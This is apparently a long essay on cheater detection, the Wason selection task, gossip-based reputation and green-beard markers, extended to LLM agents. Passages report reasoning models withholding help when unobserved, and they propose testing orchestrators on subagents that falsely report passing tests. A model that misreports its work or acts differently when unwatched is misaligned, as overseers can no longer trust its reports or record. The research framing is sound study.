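| | staying home | 52% |
| | taking out the garbage | 44% |
| | taking out the garbage, which is dangerous without the rock | 72% |
| Store procedure | a manager must approve sales over $30 | 72% |
| | a manager must sign blue inventory forms | 48% |
| | clerks must file blue forms in the right place | 32% |
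| Dover High | mothers who may have cheated | 68% |
| | volunteers who want revenge | 45% |
| | volunteers who may have made mistakes | 27% |

A fourth experiment used almost the same school rule and separated three factors: whether the volunteers could benefit from breaking it, whether they intended to, and whether they could easily do so. In the versions where cheating was difficult, the documents had code numbers, so the volunteers couldn't tell which belonged to which child. The share of participants who answered correctly was 64% with all three factors present, 46% with two, and 26% with one or none.

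These results are a serious problem for Cheng and Holyoak's theory, which does not explain why people do worse when the rule is about staying home. They also count against the idea that people learn to spot violations because violations harm them, since the taxpayers of Dover City lose just as much when a clerk places a child incorrectly by accident as when the clerk does it on purpose. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that the mind contains a mechanism for identifying cheaters that does not respond to honest mistakes.

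The evidence is weaker in places than this conclusion suggests. With 25 people in each group, the drop from 72% to 48% in the store experiment is significant only in a one-sided test. The paper describes the three factors in the fourth experiment as additive, but removing the last one made no difference, perhaps because scores had already fallen to the usual level for descriptive rules.

The result in the mistake condition also has a more ordinary explanation. A mother who cheats will only move her child into the better school, but an absent-minded clerk might just as easily send a Dover City child to the worse one. A participant looking for mistakes might therefore sensibly turn over the Dover City card as well, which would be scored as wrong. To tell whether people were ignoring mistakes or looking for them in both directions, we would need to know which wrong cards they chose.

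### Whether the task measures detection at all

Sperber and Girotto accept that people may have a mechanism for detecting cheaters, but they doubt that the selection task can show it. In their view, participants mostly choose the cards that seem relevant once they understand the point of the story, rather than reasoning about the rule. An exchange is one way to make violations seem relevant, but there are others.

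They support this with a story about a prince who has abolished unemployment benefits and the minimum wage, and who claims that everyone of working age in his country has a job. Participants chose which citizens' cards to check to test his claim. The story involves no exchange and nobody can cheat, but 70% of participants chose correctly, probably because an unemployed person is easy to imagine and would prove the prince wrong. When the prince claimed instead that everyone over 65 had no job, only 25% chose correctly.

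Relevance can also make people fail on a rule that they usually handle well. In 2001, Girotto and colleagues tested participants on the rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62% chose the correct cards. In another version, the same participants read that the rule had lapsed and had to check whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway. Only 15% chose the logically correct cards, while 71% chose the cards for travellers to East Africa and immunised travellers. A cheater detector would switch off once the rule had lapsed, so both theories can explain the fall. The relevance account also explains why most participants chose those two cards, which could reveal someone who had an unnecessary injection.

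Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby had already replied to an earlier version of this argument in *No interpretation without representation* (2000). They proposed that when a specialised mechanism and a general one both apply to a problem, the specialised one takes over because it usually has more useful knowledge. Sperber and Girotto think this gets the order wrong. A participant has to understand the story before anything in it can trigger a cheater detector, and by then the story has already made certain cards stand out.

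The wording of some experiments caused a further problem. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, point out that Cosmides had asked participants whether a character called Big Kiku "got away with cheating" anyone, as well as whether he had broken his word. Some later experiments asked only about cheating. Participants who then pick out possible cheats may just be following instructions. To show how easy this is, Sperber and Girotto asked 100 students to find the cards that might belong in a given category:

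| Category | Defining features | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cheating | Paid for, not received | 68% |
| Glider | Flies, has no engine | 73% |
| "Wason's selection" (an invented label) | Food, not Italian | 91% |

Cheats turned out to be the hardest to find. In another experiment, participants imagined trading potatoes for corn. When the instructions told them to look for people who had exchanged something with them, the most common choice was the cards that could reveal an honest exchange. They did not look for cheats automatically just because the story involved a trade. (Sperber and Girotto also repeated one of Fiddick and colleagues' original conditions and found 33% correct instead of 66%, which they could not explain.)

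The 2010 experiments largely avoid this problem because they asked participants to look for violations of the rule. Cosmides and colleagues also answer the relevance account. They argue that a violation would be most newsworthy when volunteers intended to cheat and succeeded despite the code numbers, yet participants did worse in that case than when cheating was easy. This is a good reply, but it depends on their own judgement of what participants would find relevant. Until someone can measure relevance before seeing the results, either side can explain most new findings.

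Two studies in China show how hard it is to vary only one feature of the problem. Political scientists gave the task to Chinese citizens online, partly to see whether people under an authoritarian government would still notice leaders who cheat. The main rule was that a village head who cuts welfare spending must first hold a public meeting. In the first study, with 306 people, 44% solved this problem, compared with 13% for a rule that village heads who cut welfare are fiscally conservative and 1% for a rule about codes on student documents. In the second, with 515 people, 45% solved the village problem, but 60% solved it when the story added that some heads had misused the savings for themselves, and 26% when the savings went back to the central government.

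The researchers concluded that cheater detection is universal and responds to whether the cheat benefits. The pattern matches the American one, although fewer people answered correctly. But in the version without a benefit, participants were also given a different job and told that nobody in the office knew whether the meetings were compulsory. Sperber and Girotto's cholera example suggests that doubt about whether a rule applies can lower scores by itself.

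### Mental load and memory

If a specialised mechanism finds cheats automatically, it should keep working when people are busy with something else. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, tested this with 281 Belgian students. After reading the story, some had to remember a pattern of four dots while choosing cards. This lowered scores on a descriptive rule but not on a social contract.

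In a smaller experiment, Van Lier and colleagues compared card choices with scores on a short reasoning test. Better reasoners did better on the descriptive rule (a correlation of 0.38), while the correlation for the social contract was 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero. But with about 55 people in each group, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. McKinnon and Moscovitch had earlier found that mental load hurt performance on a social contract. Van Lier and colleagues reply that participants in that study were already under load while reading the story, so they may never have understood it. This is plausible, but it supports Sperber and Girotto's point that performance depends on comprehension. Van Lier and colleagues also acknowledge that an automatic process need not be specialised.

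Memory researchers have had a similar dispute. Several studies found that people are especially good at remembering which faces belonged to cheaters. This would help someone avoid being cheated twice, and it seemed to be another part of the same mechanism. However, *Trustworthy Tricksters* reports that the pattern reverses when people expect to be exploited. In games where hardly anyone cooperates, players remember the trustworthy partners best. *Remembering Cheaters* (2022) attributes such findings to a general tendency to remember negative and unexpected information.

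*Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* comes from a research group that changed its view in a similar way. The group's early studies found better memory for bad behaviour, but later ones gave mixed results, so it now thinks people remember cheats when cheating surprises them. The original effect may also be fragile. FORRT's *No enhanced recognition memory, but better source memory for faces of cheaters*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2025 attempt to replicate one of the early findings as failed, though the p-value of 0.095 is weak evidence in either direction.

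People may do better to remember partners who surprise them than to remember only those who cheat. Where most people cheat, for example, it is more useful to remember the rare honest partner. An orchestrator with a complete log doesn't need to remember either, but it still has to choose which entries to examine. It could sensibly start with those that contradict what it expected of a subagent.

People clearly reason better about some rules than others, and the possibility of cheating is one factor that improves their reasoning. It is much less certain that humans evolved a mechanism specifically to detect cheats.

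### Language models and the four cards

Researchers have also given LLMs the test. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) used 160 problems they had written, half with descriptive rules and half with deontic rules, which state what someone must or must not do. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose both right cards and no others. The table shows the results when the prompt contained only the problem, without examples or a request to reason step by step.

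| Model | Obligations and prohibitions | Descriptive rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 67.5% | 40.0% | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 98.8% | 60.0% | 38.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% | 30.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10.0 |
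| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% | 15.0 |

Every model did better on the deontic rules, including when Abe and colleagues gave examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Across all the prompts, the gap ranged from 5 to 45 percentage points. The models' mistakes also resembled human ones, in that the models tended to choose the cards the rule named even when a "not" in the rule made those cards wrong.

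The study didn't test whether LLMs have picked up a human talent for detecting cheats. One of its deontic examples says that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. This is a safety precaution, so a nurse who forgets the gloves hasn't cheated anyone. Other rules oblige a guard to unlock a door when it is sunny, or a visitor to enter a room when a lamp is on. Nobody in these examples receives a benefit in return for meeting a requirement.

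If anything, the models' success on arbitrary obligations fits Cheng and Holyoak's theory better than the cheater-detector theory. But the comparison is loose, because the descriptive rules were arbitrary too, and many involved letters, numbers or symbols. Models may do better on rules about guards and visitors simply because those rules are more concrete. The selection task may also appear many times in their training text, a possibility that Abe and colleagues leave open.

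To find out whether a model treats cheats differently, researchers could borrow the design of the 2010 experiments. They would keep the rule and the cards the same and change only whether the story makes violations look deliberate or accidental. They would also need a safety rule for comparison, because an accident with toxic gas is as dangerous as a deliberate violation. Cosmides and colleagues report that people easily detect accidental violations of precautions. A reasoner specialised for cheats should therefore produce this pattern:

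| | Deliberate violations | Accidental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rule | Finds most of them | Misses many of them |
| Safety rule | Finds most of them | Finds most of them |

A good general reasoner would find most violations in all four cases. Four cards may be too simple a test for strong models, since gpt-oss 120B already scored 100% on the deontic rules. A harder version could give the model hundreds of records and let it inspect only ten.

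An orchestrator should find every violation, including accidental ones, and then decide which ones count against the partner. Researchers could test this decision with subagents whose behaviour they control. Suppose two subagents report that the tests passed when they didn't. One never ran them, while the other ran the wrong set because two files had similar names. The false reports are identical, so the orchestrator needs other evidence. It could check whether the subagent gained anything by the report, whether it had seen the real result, and whether it makes the same false report after someone renames the files. The experiment would measure whether the orchestrator looks for this evidence and whether it withdraws permissions only from the subagent that would make the false report again.

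### Reputation and gossip

When an agent detects a cheat, only that agent benefits unless it tells others. These reports build reputations, which let agents choose partners they have never met. Unlike a marker, which covers everyone who displays it, a reputation concerns one agent's conduct. Biologists call cooperation based on reputation indirect reciprocity, in which A helps B because B has helped others.

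Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, worked out when this can succeed among selfish agents. In their version of the donation game, two agents never meet twice, and an agent that gives help in one round is in a position to receive it in the next. If nobody else learns what a donor did, a selfish agent has no reason to help. Now suppose that recipients report honestly on donors, and agents refuse to help anyone with a reported refusal. Helping costs c now and brings b in the next round. If a payoff one round later is worth γ times as much as the same payoff today, helping is worthwhile when

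γ × b ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

This is the same trust threshold as in the donation game, with patience in place of the probability that a partner returns the favour. If the helper gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3, agents need to value the next round at least a third as much as this one. The result holds only if the game has no known final round. Otherwise, agents have no reason to help in the final round, so they have no reason to protect their reputations in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

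Cooperation is possible under these conditions but not guaranteed, because if every agent refuses to help regardless of the gossip, no single agent gains by changing. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested what LLM agents would do. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. After each encounter, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones. Agents could compare these messages with their own experience before deciding whom to help.

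Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped in the open-ended game, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time even though it gained nothing from it. Gossip consistently raised cooperation across eight LLMs and several kinds of game, including a simulated market. The agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors, and cooperation continued even when some gossipers lied or colluded. Reasoning models responded more to incentives, withholding help when no one would hear about it and helping when a good reputation would benefit them. A reasoning model's clean record may therefore show only that it knew others were watching, so operators should not treat it as evidence of how the model behaves unobserved.

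Agents can also gossip privately. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent decides after an encounter whether it is satisfied or dissatisfied enough to talk about its partner, then picks a listener from the agents it knows. This is closer to how people gossip, but it means different agents hear different things.

### How to judge a refusal

Gossip only helps if agents interpret it sensibly. If Cedar refuses to help Ash, Cedar may be selfish, or Cedar may know that Ash is a cheat. Biologists have studied several norms for telling the difference. They agree about how to treat someone who deals with a good partner, since helping is good and refusing is bad. They disagree about how to treat someone who deals with a bad one:

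| Norm | Helping a bad agent is... | Refusing a bad agent is... | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

The last column comes from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). It shows the average level of cooperation in a simulated population of 100, where the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up and everyone held the same opinion of each member.

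*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes how image scoring fails. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat loses its good reputation, while one that helps everyone keeps it. Unconditional helpers therefore spread, and cheats then exploit them.

Pires and colleagues tested which norms LLMs apply by giving 21 of them 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing another, and asking whether the person deciding was good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed when the other person had a good reputation. When the other person had a bad reputation, most models approved of helping but differed on whether refusal was acceptable. Within most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Almost every model's judgement also changed with the gender and apparent cultural background of the names,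 which should not affect how conduct is judged.

The wording of the prompt can move these judgements in opposite directions. When Pires and colleagues told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models they tested moved towards image scoring, which made them less forgiving of justified refusals. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports the reverse for two LLMs in games with several players. With basic instructions, they judged almost entirely by the act. They became more willing to approve of refusals that punish bad behaviour when told that a norm must also resist free riding and that refusing help can sometimes be acceptable. An operator who asks only for more cooperation may therefore get a judge that penalises agents for avoiding cheats.

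### What happens to an honest mistake

None of the four norms accounts for why an agent failed to help. Suppose Ash tries to help Birch, but a server crashes and the help never arrives. Birch reports a refusal, and Ash's reputation turns bad. Under image scoring, Cedar then becomes bad for refusing Ash, and Elm becomes bad for refusing Cedar, so one crash damages three reputations. Under simple standing, Cedar and Elm would do nothing wrong by refusing Ash, and Ash could recover by helping someone else. Shunning is the harshest norm because anyone who must decide whether to help Ash becomes bad whatever they choose.

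Stern judging limits the damage only while everyone has the same information. If Cedar hasn't heard about the crash and helps Ash, Elm, who has heard Birch's report, will think badly of Cedar for helping a bad agent. If Fir agrees with Cedar, Elm and Fir will then disagree about Cedar as well as Ash. When Pires and colleagues let each member of the population keep its own opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. It fell less under Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring. Strict judging therefore works poorly when agents rely on private gossip.

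Too much leniency also does harm. GPT-4o's judgments came close to the simple standing norm, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help someone with a good reputation. Selfish refusals therefore went unpunished, which was enough to keep cooperation low in the simulation. Forgiving honest mistakes works only if agents can distinguish those mistakes from selfish refusals.

Agents that can fine one another may do even worse. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested LLMs in a public-goods game, in which players pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. Without punishment, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and only one contributed less. When agents could pay to punish one another, they did so in a median of 97% of runs. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most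 on punishment (correlation −0.84). Two Qwen models never punished anybody, and their contributions didn't change. With only eleven models, it is hard to rule out that falling contributions provoked the punishment, but there is little sign that fines helped.

These experiments show that LLM agents can sustain cooperation through gossip, but not how often they punish honest mistakes. A persistent defector is much easier to identify than a good partner that fails once. Researchers could make a random 5% of attempts to help fail in Zhu and colleagues' game, then measure how long the affected agents go without help. They could run the game once with gossip that reports only the outcome and once with gossip that includes the error log. If the log shortens exclusion for agents whose help failed but not for agents that refused to help, the agents are using it to distinguish accidents from cheating.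 The log would have to come from the server, because an agent that refused to help could falsely report a crash.

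## Using shared markers to find cooperators

Gossip can't help an agent judge a stranger whom nobody has dealt with. The agent may still notice that the stranger has the same badge or accent, and it could help anyone who shares its marker. This rule requires no memory or informants. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether it could evolve and whether it could last.

### Green beards

Natural selection can favour helping relatives, even when it harms the helper, because relatives share genes. The usual condition is r × b > c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is the benefit to the recipient, and c is the harm to the helper. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so selection favours helping a sibling when the benefit is more than twice the harm.

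William Hamilton, who worked out this condition, also asked whether a gene could direct help to its other carriers regardless of kinship. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour*, Hamilton (1964) reasoned that such a gene would need to produce a perceptible feature, the ability to perceive it, and a social response to it. A single gene might not produce all three, so he imagined a "supergene" that could. Any two carriers are effectively identical for that gene, so r is 1 and selection on it favors helping whenever b exceeds c, even between strangers.

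Richard Dawkins named the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he imagined a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. Biologists now use "green beard" for any heritable trait that produces a visible marker and makes its carriers recognize and help others with that marker. Hamilton admitted that this sounded improbable, but replied that people could say the same of animals choosing mates that resemble them, which has evolved many times. He also expected that animals that favor their own kind when giving help might favor other kinds as targets when fighting or stealing.

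The best-studied green beard is FLO1, a gene in brewer's yeast. It makes a sticky protein on the surface of the cell, and cells with an active copy clump together in their thousands. Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues (2008), in *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*, measured how clumping harms and helps the cells. Clumped cells grew at less than a quarter of the speed of loose ones, probably because little food or oxygen reaches the inside of a clump. Making the protein reduced the laboratory strain's fitness by 3% even when the cells couldn't clump. But over a hundred times as many clumped cells as loose ones survived exposure to peroxide or an antifungal drug.

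When Smukalla and colleagues mixed equal numbers of cells with and without active FLO1, fewer than 1% of the cells with active FLO1 stayed loose, while most of the cells without it did. Some free riders still got into the flocs, and with natural strains, 32% of the cells there had no active FLO1. Some of these formed the outermost layer, where they were unprotected and shielded the cells inside.

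To check that the one gene mattered more than general relatedness, the team put FLO1 into a second species of yeast that normally never clumps. The resulting flocs contained both species in equal proportions. Most brewer's yeast cells without active FLO1 stayed outside the flocs, although they were much more closely related to the brewer's yeast inside than the second species was.

The explanation is probably mechanical. When two cells both make the protein, each grips the other, and this bond is stronger than a one-way grip. A yeast cell can hardly fake the marker, because the same stickiness both identifies a helper and provides the help.

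Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, found a similar gene, gsf2, in another yeast that clumps in acid. In a mix that began with equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers, carriers made up more than 80% of the cells in clumps after 36 hours and less than 20% of the loose cells. Non-carriers slowed the growth of carriers in the same flask. But when non-carriers started at about 1% of the cells, their share stayed about the same in ordinary conditions and fell in acid. Eight of 36 strains from around the world had a broken copy of the gene, perhaps because clumping is wasteful where there is no acid.

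### What mimics do to a marker

Most markers are easier to separate from the behavior they signal than stickiness is. Biologists call an animal that has the beard but doesn't cooperate a "falsebeard", which is a mimic as defined here. The donation game shows how much damage mimics do.

Suppose a share x of a large population are marked cooperators, who help anyone with the marker. A share y are mimics, who display the marker and help nobody. The rest have no marker and help nobody. Everyone meets partners at random. A cooperator gets b from other cooperators and pays c to help cooperators and mimics alike, so its average payoff is

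bx − c(x + y).

A mimic earns bx, and an unmarked non-helper earns 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Shares | Cooperator | Mimic | Unmarked non-helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3, y = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| x = 0.1, y = 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Cooperators do better than the unmarked when

x / (x + y) > c/b.

The left side is the proportion of marked agents who are genuine, and the right side is the trust threshold, here 1/3. In the first row, 3/4 of the marked agents are genuine, so a cooperator benefits from helping them. In the second row, only 1/5 are genuine, so a cooperator would do better to stop helping.

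Meeting the threshold doesn't protect cooperators for long, because a mimic always earns c(x + y) more than a cooperator. Suppose each group grows in proportion to 1 plus its payoff, starting from the first row:

| Generation | Cooperators | Mimics | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| 6 | 20% | 75% | 5% |

For three generations the cooperators increase and the marker appears to work. By the sixth, only about a fifth of the marked agents are cooperators, and the rest are mimics. Agents can keep using a marker to find cooperators only if something limits the mimics or if cooperators can switch to a new marker before the old one becomes useless.

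### Helping whoever is similar enough

One well-known model seemed to show that arbitrary markers could support cooperation without such protection. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) simulated 100 agents, each with a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helps a partner if their tags differ by no more than its own tolerance. For example, an agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 helps partners with tags from 0.48 to 0.52.

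In each generation, every agent has three chances to help a random partner. Helping lowers the agent's score by 0.1 and raises the partner's by 1. The simulation then compares each agent with another random agent, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and tolerance, except that one in ten gets a random new tag and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance. Agents remember nothing, and helping does not improve an agent's chance of getting help later.

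Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents took 73.6% of their chances to help. At first, tolerances were random and agents helped about 67% of the time. Intolerant agents then did best, because they accepted help from tolerant ones and gave little back. By generation 70 of a typical run, helping had fallen to 43%. Meanwhile, a few agents that happened to have nearly the same tag did well by helping one another, and soon one such cluster made up 75–80% of the population.

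No cluster lasts. While few outsiders have similar tags, higher tolerance does its members almost no harm, so their tolerance drifts upwards. Then a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to receive the members' help but whose tolerance is too low to return it. Its offspring outbreed the cluster's members. Since the offspring share a tag, they also help one another, and they become the next cluster.

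The result depends on the settings. With two chances to help in each generation instead of three, agents helped only 4.3% of the time, because clusters rarely formed. Raising the cost of helping from 0.1 to 0.3 made almost no difference, but agents helped 24.7% of the time at a cost of 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, identified a more serious problem. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags had to help each other, and 97% of the members of an established cluster had the same tag. The simulation's rules therefore excluded the full mimic, an agent with exactly the right tag that gives nothing. When Roberts and Sherratt changed only the minimum tolerance, setting it very slightly below zero so that an agent could refuse everybody, helping fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

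Riolo and colleagues repeated this result but objected that the new version produced too many agents that never help. When they made the mutations that create such agents less common, or gave agents a separate on-off trait for refusing everyone, cooperation could emerge. How much emerged depended on many settings, and their reply gives no rates. They also argued that critics had confused the fate of one group with that of the population. Mimics can ruin any tag group, but another group with more reliable members may then take its place.

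Roberts and Sherratt's main point still holds, because agents in the original simulation had no choice about most of the help they gave. Axelrod later came close to agreeing. In a companion paper to the model described next, he and Hammond report that tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents start out biased towards similar others. The idea that cooperators can escape to a new tag has held up better, and later models showed when it works.

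### Neighbours and changing colours

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model dropped the built-in favouritism. Agents live on a grid and have one of four colours. Each inherits one rule for neighbours of its own colour and another for neighbours of other colours, and either rule can be to help or to refuse. A mimic can therefore receive help from agents of its own colour and give them none. Agents that receive more help are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring settle next to them. About three quarters of the agents ended up helping only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

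Colour helps identify cooperators here largely because offspring live near their parents. A neighbour of the same colour is probably a relative, so it has probably inherited the same rule. A mimic can exploit the helpers around it, but its offspring, which don't help it, soon surround it. Clusters of helpers then outgrow clusters of mimics.

In *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011) report that the tags in Hammond and Axelrod's model kept cooperation above the usual level for grids even when helpers gave up a lot. They also tested whether agents need to know their own tag. In their simulation, each of 40,000 agents had a list of the tags it would help and never compared a partner's tag with its own. When helpers gave up less than a quarter of what recipients gained, about 90% of agents cooperated even with only one tag,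 so living among relatives was enough. Between a quarter and a half, having more tags kept cooperation higher. Above a half, cooperation disappeared except with eight tags, when it was high on average but varied widely between runs. When helpers gave up little, the surviving agents helped only those with their own tag, even though they never checked what their own tag was.

Also in 2006, Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen studied what happens when markers change. In their model, as McAvity and colleagues describe it, agents either help or refuse those who share their colour, and they refuse everyone else. Cooperation is fairly stable as long as offspring don't always inherit colour and conduct together, and it rises with the number of colours. This is surprising because a green beard seems to need the tightest possible link between colour and conduct, but a tight link also ties cooperators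 to colours that mimics have already overrun. With a looser link, some cooperators turn up in rare colours that mimics haven't reached, and they flourish until the mimics catch up. Because their neighbours are mostly relatives, colour still partly predicts conduct in the meantime.

Both models depend on agents living among their relatives. Kroumi (2026), in *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, shows that markers can work without this, and even when agents are bad at telling markers apart. Everyone can meet everyone else, and non-helpers can have any marker. A marker consists of several features, each a whole number. The distance d between two markers is the number of single steps needed to turn one into the other. A cooperator helps a partner with probability

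e^(−αd),

where α measures how sharply it discriminates. It always helps a partner with the same marker. At α = 0.5, it helps a partner one step away 61% of the time and a partner two steps away 37% of the time.

Kroumi calculates how large b/c must be for selection to favour cooperators, meaning that they make up more than the half expected if payoffs had no effect. The answer depends on two rates of mutation. In the whole population, ν offspring per generation take a step away from their parent's marker on average, and μ offspring choose at random whether to be helpers. For markers with a great many features, the threshold is

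[4k² + (8μ + 6)k + 4μ² + 8μ + 3] / [4k(k + μ + 1)], where k = ν(1 − e^(−α)).

With μ = 1 and ν = 3, the formula gives these values:

| Discrimination | Chance of helping a partner one step away | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 90% | 7.40 |
| α = 0.5 | 61% | 2.47 |
| α = 2 | 14% | 1.64 |
| Perfect | 0% | 1.55 |

Cooperators gain from being choosy about partners, because an agent with a distant marker is less likely to share their strategy. They don't need to require an exact match, though, because going from α = 2 to exact matching barely lowers the threshold. Markers with more features also help. Families that change in different features soon stop resembling each other, so a close resemblance is better evidence of a recent common ancestor.

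How often markers and strategies mutate matters at least as much as recognition. If markers hardly ever change, helpers and non-helpers share the same marker for long periods, and the required ratio of benefit to cost becomes enormous. The required ratio also grows without limit if agents change strategy very often, since non-helpers then keep appearing among the cooperators. If markers change very fast and have at least two features, cooperation needs only a benefit greater than its cost (b > c). These results assume that payoffs only weakly affect who reproduces, so they may not describe a population in which one bad round is fatal.

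In Kroumi's model, a non-helper gets a new marker only by inheriting it or by a random step. A deliberate mimic can look for the marker that attracts the most help and copy it. Frequent marker changes will not protect cooperators from mimics that can change just as fast and can tell which marker to copy.

Cooperators can also lose the ability to recognise mimics, as Sobkowicz found in *Simulations of assortative matching*. In these simulations, 1,000 agents inspect potential partners before playing, and either side can refuse. Cooperators can pay for better recognition, and defectors can pay for better camouflage. An observer identifies a partner's type correctly with probability

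1 − r(1 − s),

where s is how openly the partner shows its type and r is how prone the observer is to error. For a well-hidden defector with s = 0.2, an observer with r = 1 is right 20% of the time, and one with r = 0.25 is right 80% of the time.

In one run, cooperators took over almost completely. With hardly any defectors left to recognise, cooperators that put fewer resources into recognition did better, and the ability declined. Four invasions by camouflaged defectors failed because enough cooperators could still detect them. A fifth, around round 1,450, came when almost none could, and defectors took over within 14 rounds. When recognition took fewer resources, the two types settled into a fairly steady mix. Success can therefore undermine marker-based cooperation. An operator that has seen no bad subagents for a year will similarly be tempted to check them less.

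### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson analysed the simplest form of escape to a new marker in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). In a population where nobody helps and everyone earns 0, a few mutants appear that share a new signal, the secret handshake. They help anyone who gives it and refuse everyone else. They earn 0 with outsiders, like the rest of the population, and b − c with one another, so they spread.

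The handshake protects cooperators only while it is secret. Once another mutant gives the signal but doesn't help, it receives the benefit b from every cooperator it meets. Helping then collapses until a new handshake appears. A secret word shared by AI agents would be vulnerable in the same way once an outsider learned it.

The outcome is different in games such as the stag hunt, where a partner has no reason to break its word. Two hunters who both hunt a stag get 4 each. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If everyone hunts hares, nobody gains by switching alone, although all would be better off hunting stags.

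Suppose a few hunters share a handshake, hunt stags with anyone who gives it, and hunt hares with everyone else. They get 4 with one another and 3 with outsiders, so they do better than the rest. A mimic who gives the handshake and then hunts a hare gets 3 but would have got 4 by hunting the stag, so it has no reason to cheat. The handshake can therefore lead the whole population to hunt stags.

### Markers that show which rules someone follows

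Many human markers may have arisen to solve problems more like the stag hunt than the donation game. People who trade, marry or share land need to agree on the rules, and following the same rules often matters more than which rules they choose. If a lender expects repayment at harvest but the borrower plans to repay at new year, they will quarrel even if both are honest.

*Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (2003), by Richard McElreath, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, models people who follow one of two norms and do better with partners who follow the same one. They can see a partner's marker but not the partner's norm. They tend to deal with people who share their marker and to copy people who are doing well. Some migrate between two regions, which would gradually erase the differences between them if nothing opposed it.

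A simplified version shows how an arbitrary marker comes to mean something. Suppose that 55% of people in red hats follow the harvest norm and 45% of people in blue hats do. Everyone deals only with people in the same colour of hat, and two people who follow the same norm each earn 1. The average payoffs are then:

| | Red hat | Blue hat |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest norm | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| New year norm | 0.45 | 0.55 |

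If people copy the highest earners, they copy red hats together with the harvest norm and blue hats together with the new year norm. Hat color then becomes a slightly better guide to the norm, which increases the advantage of matching hat and norm. The link strengthens until only migration and mistakes keep it from being perfect. The three authors expected markers to be most distinct near the borders between groups, where people most often meet others who follow different norms.

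Charles Efferson, Rafael Lalive and Ernst Fehr tested the idea in the laboratory in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism* (2008). Participants played a coordination game with markers that meant nothing at first. When they could choose their markers freely and differed in ways that others couldn't see, the markers came to predict behaviour, and participants strongly preferred partners with the same marker. The preference was weaker when the markers predicted little. This is good evidence that people can learn such a preference from its payoffs within a single session, which makes it less certain that they need an evolved one.

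A mimic gains less from this sort of marker. Suppose the process has continued until 90% of people in red hats follow the harvest norm and 90% of people in blue hats follow the new year norm. A new year follower earns 0.9 in a blue hat and 0.1 in a red one, so they lose 0.8 by wearing the wrong hat. In the donation game, by contrast, a non-helper earns 0 without the marker and bx with it. If the new year follower also learns the harvest norm, the red hat is no longer misleading, and the other people in red hats gain a good partner.

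This protection doesn't extend to cheating. A borrower who understands what "repay at harvest" means can still disappear before harvest. A marker of shared norms may even help a cheater, because people may trust someone too much when they find that person easy to deal with. Most exchanges involve both problems, since partners have to agree on the terms and then keep to them.

### Accent

Accent is plausibly a marker of this kind, because people usually acquire it, along with many of their rules, from those they grew up with. It may also be hard to copy, as Riolo and colleagues suggested in a reply to their critics.

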